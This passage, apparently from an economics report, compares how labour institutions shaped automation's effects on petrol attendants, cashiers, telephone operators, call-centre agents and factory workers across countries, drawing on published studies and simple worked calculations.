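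Part of the fall may have happened without anyone losing a job. Portland Monthly's *Oil Crisis* (2024) reports that Oregon employers had 200 vacancies for attendants in 2017 and 596 in 2022, and that they described 93 per cent of the 2022 vacancies as difficult to fill. Where employers already can't find staff, some of the jobs that self-service replaces are vacant.

Melo warns against applying the Oregon result directly to other countries, because their labour and petrol markets differ. The paper suggests a rule for transport, which means using an effect estimated in one place to predict the effect in another. Under this rule, ending a self-service ban should lower prices everywhere, in proportion to the saving in station costs. If the saving per gallon were half that in rural Oregon, prices would fall by about 2.2 cents.

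The effect on attendants is harder to generalize from one country to another, because it also depends on how easily they can find other work. Reason points out that the 48 states without bans have no crowds of unemployed attendants. But most of those states lost their attendants over decades, in an economy with many other jobs. South Africa has very high unemployment, so an attendant who lost her job there could be out of work for much longer, even with identical pumps.

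### Cashiers in France and the United States

Cashiers do much the same work in most rich countries, but the jobs differ a great deal. Françoise Carré and Chris Tilly compared shop work in seven countries in their 2017 book *Where Bad Jobs Are Better*. Eduardo Porter described their findings in a New York Times column, republished by Portside as *Retail Jobs Don't Need to Be Bad. Here's Proof*. In the United States, 42 per cent of retail workers were low-paid, earning less than two-thirds of the national median wage, compared with 23 per cent in Denmark and 18 per cent in France.

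The French minimum wage accounts for much of that gap. It was 68 per cent of the median wage, just above the low-pay threshold, so few full-time workers on the normal hourly rate could fall below that threshold. Cashiers at big French food retailers such as Carrefour earned over $2 an hour more than those at similar American companies such as Walmart.

Denmark relied more on bargaining. There, as in France, Germany and the Netherlands, unions and groups of employers negotiated pay and conditions for the whole industry, while unions represented fewer than 5 per cent of American retail workers. In Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, retailers also had to negotiate working hours with unions and often had to publish schedules weeks ahead. The Russell Sage Foundation's *New Book*, a publisher's announcement, gives the notice period in Germany as six months. American retailers could change hours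 at short notice to match customer numbers, so even workers with few hours had to keep most of the week free.

The rules on part-time pay differ too. In American retail, part-timers earned two-thirds of full-timers' hourly wage, while employers in the European Union had to pay both the same rate. A French supermarket therefore saves less by splitting one full-time job into two part-time ones, and French cashiers mostly work full time. Extra pay for evenings and weekends also makes long opening hours more expensive. In *A Global Look at What Makes U.S. Retail Jobs so Bad*, Carré and Tilly note that an American shopper in Paris might be surprised to find shops closed on Sundays and late in the evening, cashiers sitting down, and customers bagging their own groceries.

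Bagging makes productivity harder to compare. Large French food stores sold about twice as much per hour as American ones, and value added per employee was about 12 per cent higher. Porter presents this as evidence that shops can afford better jobs. But French customers bagged their own groceries, which American employees did for their customers, and this raises sales per employee. Shorter opening hours also raise sales per hour, because customers do the same shopping in less time. Planning rules that limit the size and number of shops reduce competition, so French retailers can charge more and have more money for wages.

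Askenazy, Berry and colleagues (2012), in *Working in large food retailers in France and the USA*, studied the same two countries through interviews at food retailers and national statistics. They also name wage-setting institutions as a key cause of the differences, but add family roles and shopping habits, so minimum wages and unions don't explain the whole gap. Public child care, for example, makes it easier for French mothers to work full time, which gives employers there more applicants for full-time jobs.

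European retailers tend to adopt American practices towards their staff when they open shops in the United States, which is the best evidence against a purely cultural explanation. But labour law is only one of the things that changes, because these companies also face different competitors and customers there.

Carré told Porter that a higher minimum wage, help with health care and paid sick days would do the most for American retail workers, but "you don't get those things without a strong labor movement." This fits the earlier point that strong unions may win several protections at once. Carré and Tilly found that shop jobs were slowly getting worse in every country they studied, as European employers found ways round the rules. The decline was less widespread in Europe than in the United States.

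This evidence covers the quality of cashiers' jobs at one time, not how automation changed those jobs. French cashiers may have been better off than American ones before either country had self-checkouts.

### Self-checkout and the price of labour

Higher pay for cashiers makes replacing them more worthwhile. Conversely, *Sociotechnical Change in British Supermarkets* (Winton, 2025) discusses how low pay and insecure work have slowed the spread of technology in shops, because cheap labour makes long-term investment less attractive. Self-checkout is an exception because it pays for itself quickly. Winton takes this point from *Change and Uncertainty, Not Apocalypse* (Carré, Tilly and colleagues, 2020), which contrasts self-checkouts with more sophisticated systems that have much higher upfront costs.

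At the end of 2019, Germany had fewer than 3,000 of Europe's 117,000 self-checkouts, or under 3 per cent, according to DW's *Our love-hate relationship with self-checkouts*. If wages alone decided how many shops installed, Germany's industry-wide agreements should have led to many more. Germany has probably installed many since. One possible reason for the slow start is that Germans used cash more than people in many neighbouring countries, and a machine that counts notes and gives change costs more than one that only takes cards. If so, payment habits protected German cashiers for a while, more than labour rules did.

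Union contracts have also limited self-checkout lanes at some American supermarkets, but those supermarkets compete with non-union chains such as Walmart. If the machines cut costs, a contract that covers only some shops puts them at a disadvantage, and employers can use that to press for looser terms. An industry-wide agreement avoids this problem because rivals have to follow the same rules, at least until shoppers move to companies outside it.

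Self-checkout may do little for workers even where it spreads. Brookings treats it as an example of "so-so technologies", which replace people without saving much money. Shops still need staff to help customers and prevent theft, and the remaining savings may be too small to lower prices and bring in many more shoppers. American retail workers interviewed by Brookings believed companies had chosen the machines to raise short-term profits, and one cashier described herself as "the most costly thing there".

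Shops could move cashiers to other work, such as advising customers or preparing food, if the cashiers had the training. German apprenticeships give shop workers a wider range of skills, so a German supermarket should find this easier than an American one. A paper from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, argues that few retailers will train staff extensively on their own because they compete on price. It points to agreements between unions, employers and the state in the Nordic countries. In Sweden, a programme costing about €1 billion a year lets people retrain for long periods on 80 per cent of their former salary. Like the Danish system, it does more to protect a cashier's income than to keep her in her job.

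Carré and Tilly regard the United States as close to an extreme among rich countries. Tilly and Carré (2025), in *Digital Transformation of Retail Work*, add that American retailers, long slow to adopt technology except in logistics, have recently invested heavily in digital tools, including AI. American studies of self-checkout may therefore describe the effect of the machines under unusually weak labour rules, and their findings may not apply to Denmark or France.

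### Staffing rules and the duty to accept cash

Some governments now regulate the machines directly instead of the terms of employment. In 2025 Long Beach, California, set a minimum number of staff for the self-checkout machines in large food shops and pharmacies. How fast customers scan determines whether such a rule protects jobs or keeps shops from using the machines.

If customers scan at s times the speed of a cashier and the shop needs one supervisor for every r machines, the share of staff time saved is 1 − 1/(r × s). The table assumes that customers scan at half a cashier's speed (s = 0.5) and that the machines are always busy.

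| Machines per supervisor | Cashiers' work done by customers | Staff time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 6 | 3.0 | 67% |

If the law allows only two machines per supervisor, the shop saves no labour and has little reason to install them, so the rule protects every cashier's job. With three machines per supervisor, the shop may install them and cut a third of the staff time, half of what it would cut with six. The same rule protects fewer jobs as machines improve or customers learn to scan faster. If customers reach 80 per cent of a cashier's speed, three machines per supervisor would save 58 per cent of the staff time.

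A fixed staffing minimum works differently from a staffing ratio. Basker and colleagues mention a Michigan law that requires at least one attendant on duty whenever a petrol station is open, mainly to supervise the pumps. The law protects a job at a small station or on a night shift, but it makes almost no difference at a busy station with twenty pumps, because the owner can add pumps without adding staff.

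Laws requiring shops to accept cash protect customers more than cashiers. New Jersey, which also bans self-service petrol, has required most shops to accept cash since 2019, so people without bank accounts can buy food in the same shops as everyone else. But a supermarket can comply with a few staffed tills, or in some cases with machines that take notes and coins. The rule may therefore slow the move to card-only checkouts without keeping many cashiers in work.

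## Telephone operators and call-centre workers

Dial telephones shifted work to customers about half a century before self-service petrol did. Before dialling, a caller gave the number to an operator, who joined the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. With a dial, the caller sent the number to the exchange as electrical pulses, and machinery made the connection. AT&T, which ran most American telephones, needed two or three years to prepare an exchange for dial service but only a few minutes to switch it over.

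### American cities that switched to dial

AT&T was the largest employer in the United States by 1920, and about half its staff were operators. Nearly all the operators were young, white, American-born women, partly because the company did not hire Black operators until after 1940. About 4 per cent of working women in that group were operators at any one time. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, so nearly 14 per cent of the women born around 1900 did the job at some point.

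Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, traced what happened when telephone operators' jobs disappeared. AT&T's regional companies kept no national list of when cities switched to dial, so the researchers supplemented company records by searching more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They concentrated on 2,845 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because these usually switched all at once. By 1940, 261 of them had switched. Similar cities often switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939.

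The researchers compared censuses from 1910 to 1940 using an equation that, in simplified form, is:

Y = β × (dial service in use) + city effect + year effect + controls

Y is an outcome such as the percentage of a city's young women who had a job, and β is the effect of dial service. The city and year effects serve the same purpose as the subtractions in the triple difference, and the controls let larger and smaller cities follow different trends.

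Population explained which cities AT&T converted far better than any other characteristic did, and employment had not been moving differently in the cities that were about to switch. This makes it less likely that AT&T chose the cities where women could most easily find other work, which would have made the estimate wrong. Cities where operators had formed a union by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to convert by 1940. This fits the finding that organised workers give employers a reason to automate, but the evidence is weak because company unions replaced the operators' independent unions in the early 1920s and the link disappears in some versions of the analysis.

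Inventors had developed automatic switching by the early 1890s, but AT&T did not convert its last exchange until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay to the many links between switching and the rest of AT&T's business, which the company had to reorganise first. Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets. Most operators were therefore unaffected for decades after it became possible to automate their main task.

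### Current operators and those who came after

The number of young operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 per cent after it switched to dial service. Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 women who were already operators from one census to the next, using family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online because most of the women changed their names when they married. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood. The table shows the effect of dial service on the operators ten years later, in percentage points.

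| Outcome ten years later | All operators | Aged 26 or over at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Still an operator at a telephone company | −8.7 | −13.9 |
| In work | −4.2 | −6.6 |
| In a lower-paying occupation, among those in work | +10.5 | +9.0 |

The effects look modest because most women left the switchboard within ten years anyway. Older operators were the most likely to have made a career of the work, and they lost the most. Few moved to other jobs at the telephone company. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later and 33 had found jobs elsewhere. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and earned less afterwards.

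AT&T could have avoided many dismissals. If 40 per cent of operators left each year and the company hired no permanent replacements during three years of preparation, only 22 of every 100 operators would remain. That 78 per cent reduction is close to the cut of up to 80 per cent that AT&T expected in large cities, and temporary staff could have covered the switchboards until the last day. But turnover was probably highest among the youngest, so many of the remaining 22 would have been older women with the most to lose.

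The women who reached working age after the switch fared better. Dial service reduced the share of young, white, American-born women working as operators by 0.66 percentage points, but the share in any job rose by 0.03 points. The 95 per cent range for the second figure runs from about −0.8 to +0.9, so the data are consistent with a full recovery but do not quite rule out a loss as large as the fall in operator jobs.

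The share of working young women employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant jobs rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5. Women aged 16 to 20 went mainly into restaurants, and their typical occupation paid about 2 per cent less than before.

Feigenbaum and Gross found that most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. They interpret this as new work that employers created because suitable women were available, much like the reinstatement in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. They reach this conclusion largely by ruling out other explanations, since the census does not record the tasks people did. Cheaper or faster calls do not explain the recovery, because telephone companies usually raised their charges after a conversion, and dialling saved a business less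 than an hour and a half per telephone each year.

Young women's employment recovered less in cities with a lot of manufacturing, which mostly employed men. In cities where the Great Depression struck hardest, it fell after the switch. The same company installed the same machines under the same national labour law in all these cities, but outcomes depended on whether other employers were hiring. A researcher comparing a booming country with one in recession could easily have mistaken a difference this large for an effect of institutions.

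### The missing European and Japanese evidence

State-run networks should provide a good comparison, because public employees are often hard to dismiss. The Post Office ran almost all British telephones from 1912, and a government ministry ran Japan's until after the Second World War. The dates of automation are well known for some countries. Switzerland finished converting in 1959, and Britain closed its last manual exchange in 1976. But there does not appear to be a study of a European or Japanese network that follows individual operators as Feigenbaum and Gross did.

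Such a study would need the date on which each town switched, records that link the same women over time, and details of their contracts, since some state operators had permanent posts and others were temporary. It would also need to account for rules on marriage. Until 1946, the British Post Office generally required women to resign when they married, so it could reduce its staff by not replacing them. A network could therefore have automated without dismissing anyone, even if its operators had little job security.

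### Call centres in 17 countries

Call centres offer better international evidence, because they spread through many countries at about the same time and use similar equipment. The Global Call Center Project, a network of more than 40 researchers, sent managers in each country an identical questionnaire, mostly between 2003 and 2006. *The Global Call Centre Report* (Holman, Batt and Holtgrewe, 2007) summarises the answers from 2,477 centres in 17 countries, which together employed 475,000 people. The typical call lasted a little over three minutes almost everywhere. Software recorded the length of each call and the number each agent handled, so managers in every country could monitor staff closely if they chose to.

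They varied widely in how closely they did so and how much freedom they gave staff. The table divides the countries into eight coordinated economies, four liberal ones and five that had industrialised recently, such as India and Brazil. The coordinated group is defined more broadly than usual and includes Israel and Spain.

| | Coordinated | Liberal | Recently industrialised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centres with a union agreement, a works council or both | 71% | 22% | 36% |
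| Typical frequency of monitoring | Monthly | Fortnightly | Weekly or more |
| Typical staff turnover per year | 15% | 25% | 23% |
| Agents in low-quality jobs | 33% | 67% | 82% |

Holman and colleagues call a job low-quality if workers have little freedom and are monitored often, so the measure leaves out pay and job security. Managers answered the questions, and agents might have described their jobs differently. Some countries differ sharply from others in their group and from the averages above. Annual turnover was 4 per cent in Austria and 40 per cent in India.

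In *The effects of national institutions and collective bargaining arrangements on job quality*, Virginia Doellgast, Ursula Holtgrewe and Stephen Deery analysed 1,734 call centres in eight countries. Centres in the coordinated economies dismissed fewer people, monitored workers less and gave them more say in how they did their jobs. Across the eight countries, jobs were also better in centres with collective bargaining and in in-house centres. Part of the difference between countries may therefore come from differences between types of workplace, since union agreements and works councils are far more common in coordinated economies.

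The kind of customer mattered as well. Among centres serving the general public, 40 per cent used automated voice menus that replace agents, compared with 25 per cent of those serving businesses. Business centres were more likely to combine email and fax with newer tools that help agents serve callers, such as customer databases (38 per cent, compared with 22 per cent). They also paid about 10 per cent more and gave agents more freedom, although fewer of them had union representation. Centres in the same industry and country can therefore use technology to replace some agents and help others, depending on how much their customers are worth.

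### Outsourcing as a way round the rules

Contractors ran a third of the centres but employed more than half of the workers.

| | In-house centres | Outsourced centres |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time permanent staff | 74% | 63% |
| Initial training | 20 days | 14 days |
| Typical frequency of monitoring | Monthly | Weekly |
| Annual turnover | 19% | 25% |
| Centres with low-quality jobs | 32% | 53% |
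| Calls per agent per day | 65 | 80 |

In-house agents earned 6 per cent more than the typical agent in their country, and outsourced agents earned 12 per cent less. In-house pay was therefore about a fifth higher than outsourced pay. Holman and colleagues give the gap as 18 per cent, which is the difference between the two percentages. Outsourced centres do more telephone selling and often handle simpler work, so some of the gap reflects different jobs.

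Labour makes up about 70 per cent of a call centre's costs in the richer countries. If a contractor pays its workers 17 per cent less for the same work, total costs fall by about 12 per cent, before counting the contractor's profit and the expense of managing the contract. The saving is larger if the contractor's agents also handle more calls.

Collective agreements can increase or reduce this saving. The table, calculated from typical full-time earnings in the report, shows how much more agents earned when covered by an agreement, and how much more they earned in-house than at a contractor.

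| | Extra pay with a collective agreement | Extra pay in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0% | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 7% | 11% |
| Denmark | 10% | 21% |
| France | 17% | 23% |
| Netherlands | 28% | 44% |
| United States | 28% | 16% |
| Germany | 33% | 27% |
| Canada | 38% | 34% |

On this measure, German employers had as much reason as American ones to move work outside collective agreements. Swedish employers had none, because in-house and outsourced centres paid the same, though contractors were still cheaper for other reasons. The Netherlands and France both had national bargaining for outsourced centres, yet the Dutch pay gap was nearly the largest of all, perhaps because the contractors' agreement set lower rates.

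Strict rules encourage outsourcing in two ways. A bank's own call centre normally comes under the bank's agreement with its union, while a contractor often belongs to no established industry and may have no agreement. Dismissal rules also make it expensive to keep enough permanent staff for the busiest weeks, so companies hire contractors, who can meet changing demand with temporary workers. In Spain, contractors ran half the centres and 44 per cent of agents had temporary contracts. Denmark, where dismissal is easy, used far fewer temporary and part-time staff than most other coordinated economies. Fewer than a fifth of American centres were outsourced, perhaps because American companies faced fewer such rules.

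Rules are only part of the reason. India had the highest share of outsourced centres, at 80 per cent, because most of them served customers abroad. In South Korea, where the industry grew up just after the 1997 financial crisis, the average centre had 60 per cent of its staff on temporary contracts because employers wanted cheaper labour and hoped to avoid unions.

### Restructuring at the former telephone monopolies

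Governments opened telephone markets to competition in the 1980s and 1990s, and the former monopolies cut jobs and costs. In *Exit, Voice, and Solidarity*, Doellgast (2022) compares these cuts in the United States and nine European countries, including Germany, Sweden, Italy and Poland. She finds that unions' success in protecting jobs and pay depended on a combination of three conditions: limits on employers' ability to leave an agreement or cut staff, legal and bargaining support for workers' representatives, and unions that also organised people at subsidiaries, contractors and temporary agencies.

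The combination matters because employers can get round any one of these. France Télécom's experience shows what can happen when dismissal is difficult but workers have little influence. Most of its staff had kept civil servant status after privatisation, so the company could not simply dismiss them. In 2006 it set out to shed 22,000 staff in three years, and managers pressed people to leave through repeated transfers and unsuitable jobs. Some employees killed themselves. In 2019 a Paris court convicted the company and its former chief executive of harassment.

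Deutsche Telekom lowered pay despite its strong works councils and union. In 2007 it moved about 50,000 employees to new service subsidiaries, where they worked longer hours for less money. The union went on strike and won several years of protection from dismissal, but could not stop the transfer. Representation and job security together prevented compulsory redundancies in this case, but they did not protect wages without an agreement that set equal pay across the subsidiaries.

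American unions at the former Bell companies had strong contracts but little help from the law, as the United States has no works council legislation. Collective agreements covered fewer than 10 per cent of the American call centres in Holman and colleagues' survey, so companies had many non-union contractors to choose from. Unionising those contractors would have made outsourcing less attractive, much as industry-wide agreements did in Sweden.

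The most useful pairs of institutions appear to be dismissal protection with strong workplace representation, which limits forced departures, and strong representation with agreements covering contractors, which limits outsourcing. The evidence comes from detailed case studies, which are good for showing how employers got round the rules but less good for measuring how many jobs each institution saved. With three conditions and only ten countries, there is on average little more than one country for each combination. The companies also differed in their debts, owners and competitors.

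### AI in customer support

Call centres were among the first workplaces to use generative AI on a large scale. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by online chat for a software company. The company gave its agents an AI assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use, change or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained most, while the best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers.

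This looks like augmentation, but the study does not measure whether the company later employed fewer people. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, so the results may not apply to workers in countries with different institutions. If AI mainly helps newcomers, the gain will be smaller where staff stay longer. In coordinated economies, 16 per cent of call-centre workers had been in the job for less than a year, compared with 38 per cent in the recently industrialised group. If an assistant raised newcomers' output by 30 per cent and everyone else's by 5 per cent, average output would rise by 9 per cent in the coordinated group and 14.5 per cent in the recently industrialised group.

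If agents become 15 per cent more productive and customers have the same number of problems, a call centre needs 13 per cent fewer agents. Lower costs are unlikely to bring in many more calls, since most people contact customer support only when something goes wrong. The higher the centre's staff turnover, the faster it could make that reduction just by leaving vacancies unfilled.

| | Annual turnover | Time to reduce staff by 13% |
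|---|---|---|
| India | 40% | 3 months |
| Typical liberal economy | 25% | 6 months |
| Typical coordinated economy | 15% | 10 months |
| Austria | 4% | 3.4 years |

In most countries, an employer could absorb the whole gain within a year without dismissing anyone, so the loss would fall on people looking for call-centre work. Austrian employers would have to retrain people, offer early retirement or make redundancies, so dismissal law and works councils would matter more there. The turnover figures date from the mid-2000s and may have changed. The calculation also implies that gradual staff cuts are harder where jobs are good, because people stay in them.

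### Agreements on monitoring and job cuts

AI also makes monitoring cheaper, because software can score every call while a supervisor can listen to only a few. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Since 2021, councils assessing AI have also been able to bring in an expert at the employer's expense. Norwegian law requires employers to discuss monitoring measures with workers' representatives, who can influence the decision but not veto it.

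Neither the United States nor Canada has works councils, so call-centre staff there depend mainly on union contracts. The Communications Workers of America, the main union in American telecoms, has long negotiated limits on call monitoring, but these apply only where it has a contract. In Holman and colleagues' survey, agreements covered 16 per cent of Canadian centres and even fewer American ones. Companies in both countries can therefore use AI to supervise staff closely in most centres without asking anyone's permission, although state and provincial privacy laws may restrict them.

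Control over monitoring may also give works councils some influence over jobs. An assistant that learns from the best agents' conversations needs recordings of them, and a council could ask for guarantees on staffing or retraining before agreeing to the recording. The Australian union challenged the voice-bot redundancies only after the bank had announced them, but a German employer would need the council's consent before starting such a system.

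Large telephone companies have continued to cut jobs, but AI is only part of the reason. In 2023 the British company BT said it would reduce its workforce, including contractors, from 130,000 to between 75,000 and 90,000 by 2030. It attributed about 10,000 of the losses to AI and automation, and many of the others to finishing its fibre network and having less equipment to maintain. The American company Verizon announced more than 13,000 job cuts in November 2025, mainly to simplify its organisation. In Spain, Telefónica agreed with its unions in early 2024 that about 3,400 employees, most of them older, would leave voluntarily with compensation, much like the arrangement at Italian banks.

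## Industrial robots and tests across many countries

The best-known American and German studies of industrial robots use the same robot counts and nearly the same method, so researchers can compare countries more closely on robots than on cash machines or call centres. The two studies reach different results, and the German researchers think labour institutions may explain part of the difference.

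### Predicting robots from local industry

No agency recorded how many robots each town had. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, therefore predicted the number from what people in each area made, and Dauth and colleagues adapted the method for Germany. The prediction is:

Exposure of an area = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × national growth in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

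Suppose car makers added 50 robots per thousand workers and all other industries added 1. A town with 10 per cent of its jobs in car making has an exposure of 5.9 robots per thousand workers, and a town with 1 per cent has an exposure of about 1.5. If the share of the population with jobs then falls by 1.7 percentage points more in the first town, each extra robot per thousand workers lowers that share by about 0.39 points.

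Acemoglu and Restrepo used job shares from 1970, before robots could have influenced them. They also subtracted the robots an industry would have needed to keep up with its growth in output. If an industry had 10 robots per thousand workers and its output grew by 20 per cent, it would have needed 2 more, so a rise to 15 would count as an increase of 3.

Some robot purchases have causes that also affect jobs directly, such as union wage demands at American car makers or a recession in Detroit. To exclude such cases, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the growth of robots in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. A French car maker does not buy robots because of a recession in Detroit, so growth common to France and the United States probably reflects better and cheaper robots. Dauth and colleagues did the same for Germany,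 using robots in seven other European countries.

The hold-up theory predicts that strong unions lead employers to buy more robots, but this step largely filters out any such extra purchases. The estimates therefore measure how jobs respond to robots, and they leave out most of any effect that a country's institutions have on how many robots its employers buy.

### The United States and Germany

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 American commuting zones, areas where people live and work, between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the employed share of a zone's population by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 per cent. Each robot eliminated about six jobs, including jobs lost because people in the area had less to spend. The losses were largest in manufacturing but extended to construction, shops and personal services. Employment had not been falling faster in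 the zones most exposed to robots between 1970 and 1990, and the results held when the car industry was excluded.

The better-known national figures, 0.2 points for employment and 0.42 per cent for wages, are smaller than the local ones because cheaper goods and higher profits also benefit people elsewhere in the country. The employment figure equals about 3.3 jobs lost per robot. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated the national figures with a model of trade between areas, so they depend on more assumptions than the local ones.

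Dauth and colleagues compared 402 German areas between 1994 and 2014. Each extra robot reduced factory employment by about 1.7 jobs and came with about 2.0 new jobs outside manufacturing.

| | United States, 1990–2007 | Germany, 1994–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Robots added per thousand workers | about 1 | about 4.6 |
| Change in local jobs per robot | −6 | +0.3 |
| Jobs outside manufacturing | Fell in construction, shops and personal services | Rose, mainly in services to other firms |

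The German estimates are less certain than they appear in this table. Areas with similar industries tend to experience the same shocks, so treating them as independent can make results look too precise. When Dauth and colleagues allowed for this, the 95 per cent ranges for both the factory losses and the service gains included zero. For total jobs, the range runs from 1.9 lost to 2.5 gained per robot. A more conventional calculation gives a wider range, from 4.0 lost to 4.6 gained. The American loss of six jobs is outside both ranges, so the two countries probably did differ, although the American study used conventional methods and its estimate may also look too precise.

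Most of the German factory jobs lost to robots would otherwise have gone to people who did not yet work in those factories. Of every 100 jobs lost, people who started work after 1994 would have held about 53, and people from other industries, other areas or outside employment would have held another 30. Existing factory workers accounted for only 17 because, although robots made it harder for them to move to another factory, more of them stayed at their original plants.

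About three-quarters of the extra people who stayed at their plants had moved to a different occupation there, usually one that was less routine and better paid. Dauth and colleagues also followed 720,562 people who worked in manufacturing in 1994. Over the next 20 years, workers in an industry with many robots (at the 75th percentile) spent 171 more days at their original plant than those in an industry with few (at the 25th). Their total earnings were lower by 8.7 per cent of one year's pay, a difference too small to distinguish from zero, but machine operators lost about 41 per cent of a year's pay.

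Young people who would have gone into factories found jobs in services instead. In areas with more exposure to robots, more of them had university degrees and fewer had completed apprenticeships, though the difference was only about half a percentage point for an average area. If the difference grew, it would weaken the training system that is supposed to help German employers move people to new work.

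Factory jobs fell about half as much per robot in Germany as in the United States, and service jobs there rose instead of falling. German labour institutions can plausibly explain the smaller factory losses, since they make it harder to dismiss people, but they explain the growth in services less well. Almost all of that growth came from services that firms buy, such as cleaning, security and computing, while hotels, restaurants and hairdressers hardly gained. Secure wages may have kept people spending locally and so prevented the losses that American shops suffered, but they would not lead a car plant to buy more computing services. Dauth and colleagues suggest that firms may have outsourced work as they automated, in which case some of the added service jobs were factory jobs that had moved to contractors.

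### Other explanations for the gap

German car makers sell all over the world, so lower costs can bring them many more customers. Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced factory jobs about as much in car making as in other industries, but that the new service jobs came from robots in car making. They interpret this as a sign of especially large productivity gains in car making and suggest that exports increased those gains. The German result may therefore depend on what the country makes, as Bessen's model would predict. The estimated effect on total employment hardly changed when the researchers allowed for changes in trade with China and eastern Europe. But this control mainly separates the effect of robots from that of other changes in trade, so robots may still have increased exports.

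Germany also makes robots, and its exports of robot-related equipment per worker were more than six times those of the United States. These exports could raise employment nationally, but they are less likely to explain the local result, because the method compares areas that use many robots with areas that use few. The United States also gained some robot-related work. About two-thirds of the cost of a robot there goes to local companies that install, program and maintain it. Areas with more exposure to robots had more of these companies but still lost jobs overall.

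Acemoglu and Restrepo's suggested explanation, ageing, is harder to rule out. A plant that buys a robot when a worker retires does not need to lay anyone off, and it hires fewer young people, as happened in Germany. Dauth and colleagues controlled for the share of older workers in each area, but this does not remove the effect of a nationwide labour shortage.

The two studies also cover different years, and the effect of robots seems to have changed over time. *Automation and Employment over the Technology Life Cycle* (Jaccoud, Petit and colleagues, 2024) covers 163 regions in 12 western European countries from 1995 to 2017, using American investment to isolate the supply of new technology. Robots alternately raised and reduced employment over these years, and the long-run effect was small and positive. Employment rose in the last part of the first robot cycle, which ended in 2012, when robots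 had become cheaper and investment was slowing. The main American estimate stops in 2007, while the German one continues to 2014, so it probably includes more of the favourable period.

Jaccoud and colleagues also grouped regions by productivity and by industry. The effects differed in size between groups but not in direction, so timing mattered more than these regional characteristics. They did not group regions by labour institutions.

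Two countries are too few to separate institutions from these other differences, so comparisons of workplaces and areas within Germany are more useful.

### Unions and works councils in German factories

Dauth and colleagues divided the German areas into two groups by the share of workers in a union in 1993. The table shows the change in factory jobs for each extra robot per thousand workers, as a percentage of all jobs in the area in 1994. The standard errors in brackets indicate the uncertainty of each estimate.

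| | Stronger unions | Weaker unions |
|---|---|---|
| Workers kept at their original plant | +0.26 (0.12) | +0.13 (0.08) |
| People who started work after 1994 | −0.13 (0.14) | −0.42 (0.26) |
| All factory jobs | −0.26 (0.28) | −0.75 (0.54) |

The estimated loss of factory jobs was three times as large where unions were weaker, but the difference of 0.50 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.6. The extra workers kept at their plants were also too few to support a firm conclusion. These results are therefore weak evidence for the earlier claim that robots displaced German workers mainly where unions were weaker.

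If unions protected current workers at the expense of newcomers, newcomers should have lost more in areas with strong unions. The estimate has the opposite sign, although it is just as uncertain as the others.

Works councils provide a more direct test, because some plants have one and others do not. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, linked records of individual German workers to data on when plants adopted robots. Works councils made current workers less likely to leave their plant after robots arrived. Older workers, who find it hardest to get a job elsewhere, gained the most in pay and employment.

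The councils made less difference where workers were scarce, because an employer who cannot easily replace people has good reason to keep them even without a council. In terms of the earlier formula, works councils and labour shortages are substitutes, since each protects more jobs where the other is missing. This matters for the comparison with the United States, because an ageing Germany might have kept many of its factory workers even without works councils.

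Findeisen and colleagues found that councils also prevented losses of wages and earnings among workers whose jobs were easiest to automate. But the councils limited the gains of non-production workers, so part of the protection may have come at the expense of better-placed colleagues.

Plants with councils adopted robots as often as other plants. A larger share of the robots they bought were big and highly productive, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. According to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2025), a foundation linked to the German unions, the share of employees in training was normally about 5 percentage points higher in plants with a council, and the gap widened temporarily to 14.5 points during automation. Presidente finds that employers buy more robots in countries with strong employee representation, which also suggests that councils do not hold automation back.

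Employees choose whether to elect a council, so plants with councils may also be better run or have more skilled staff, which could explain some of the training and productivity gains. The finding on labour shortages makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because a plant that was simply better run would probably keep more of its staff in any labour market.

### Robots and individual workers in the Netherlands

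The Netherlands also has works councils and industry-wide agreements, so its workers should have similar protection. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) covers Dutch industrial firms and their employees from 2009 to 2020. During that period, the number of robots per 10,000 workers in Dutch industry rose from 68 in 2014 to 209 in 2020.

Firms that adopted robots produced about 15 per cent more than similar firms and employed 4 per cent more people, but employment fell at competing firms.

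Effects on workers depended on their tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues compared people whose tasks robots could do, such as routine manual workers, with everyone else. After a firm adopted robots, the first group earned about 5.4 per cent less per hour and was less likely to stay in work, while the others earned about 3.4 per cent more.

Part of this gap existed before the robots arrived. Firms that later bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots could not do. When the researchers followed the same people over time, the estimated loss fell to 1 per cent and the estimated gain to 1.5 per cent. On a wage of €20 an hour, the loss is 20 cents instead of €1.08.

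In the Dutch data, a firm counts as a robot adopter if customs and trade records show that it imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots. A firm that bought a robot from a Dutch dealer would not count, so the comparison group may include some adopters. This would probably make the estimated effects too small.

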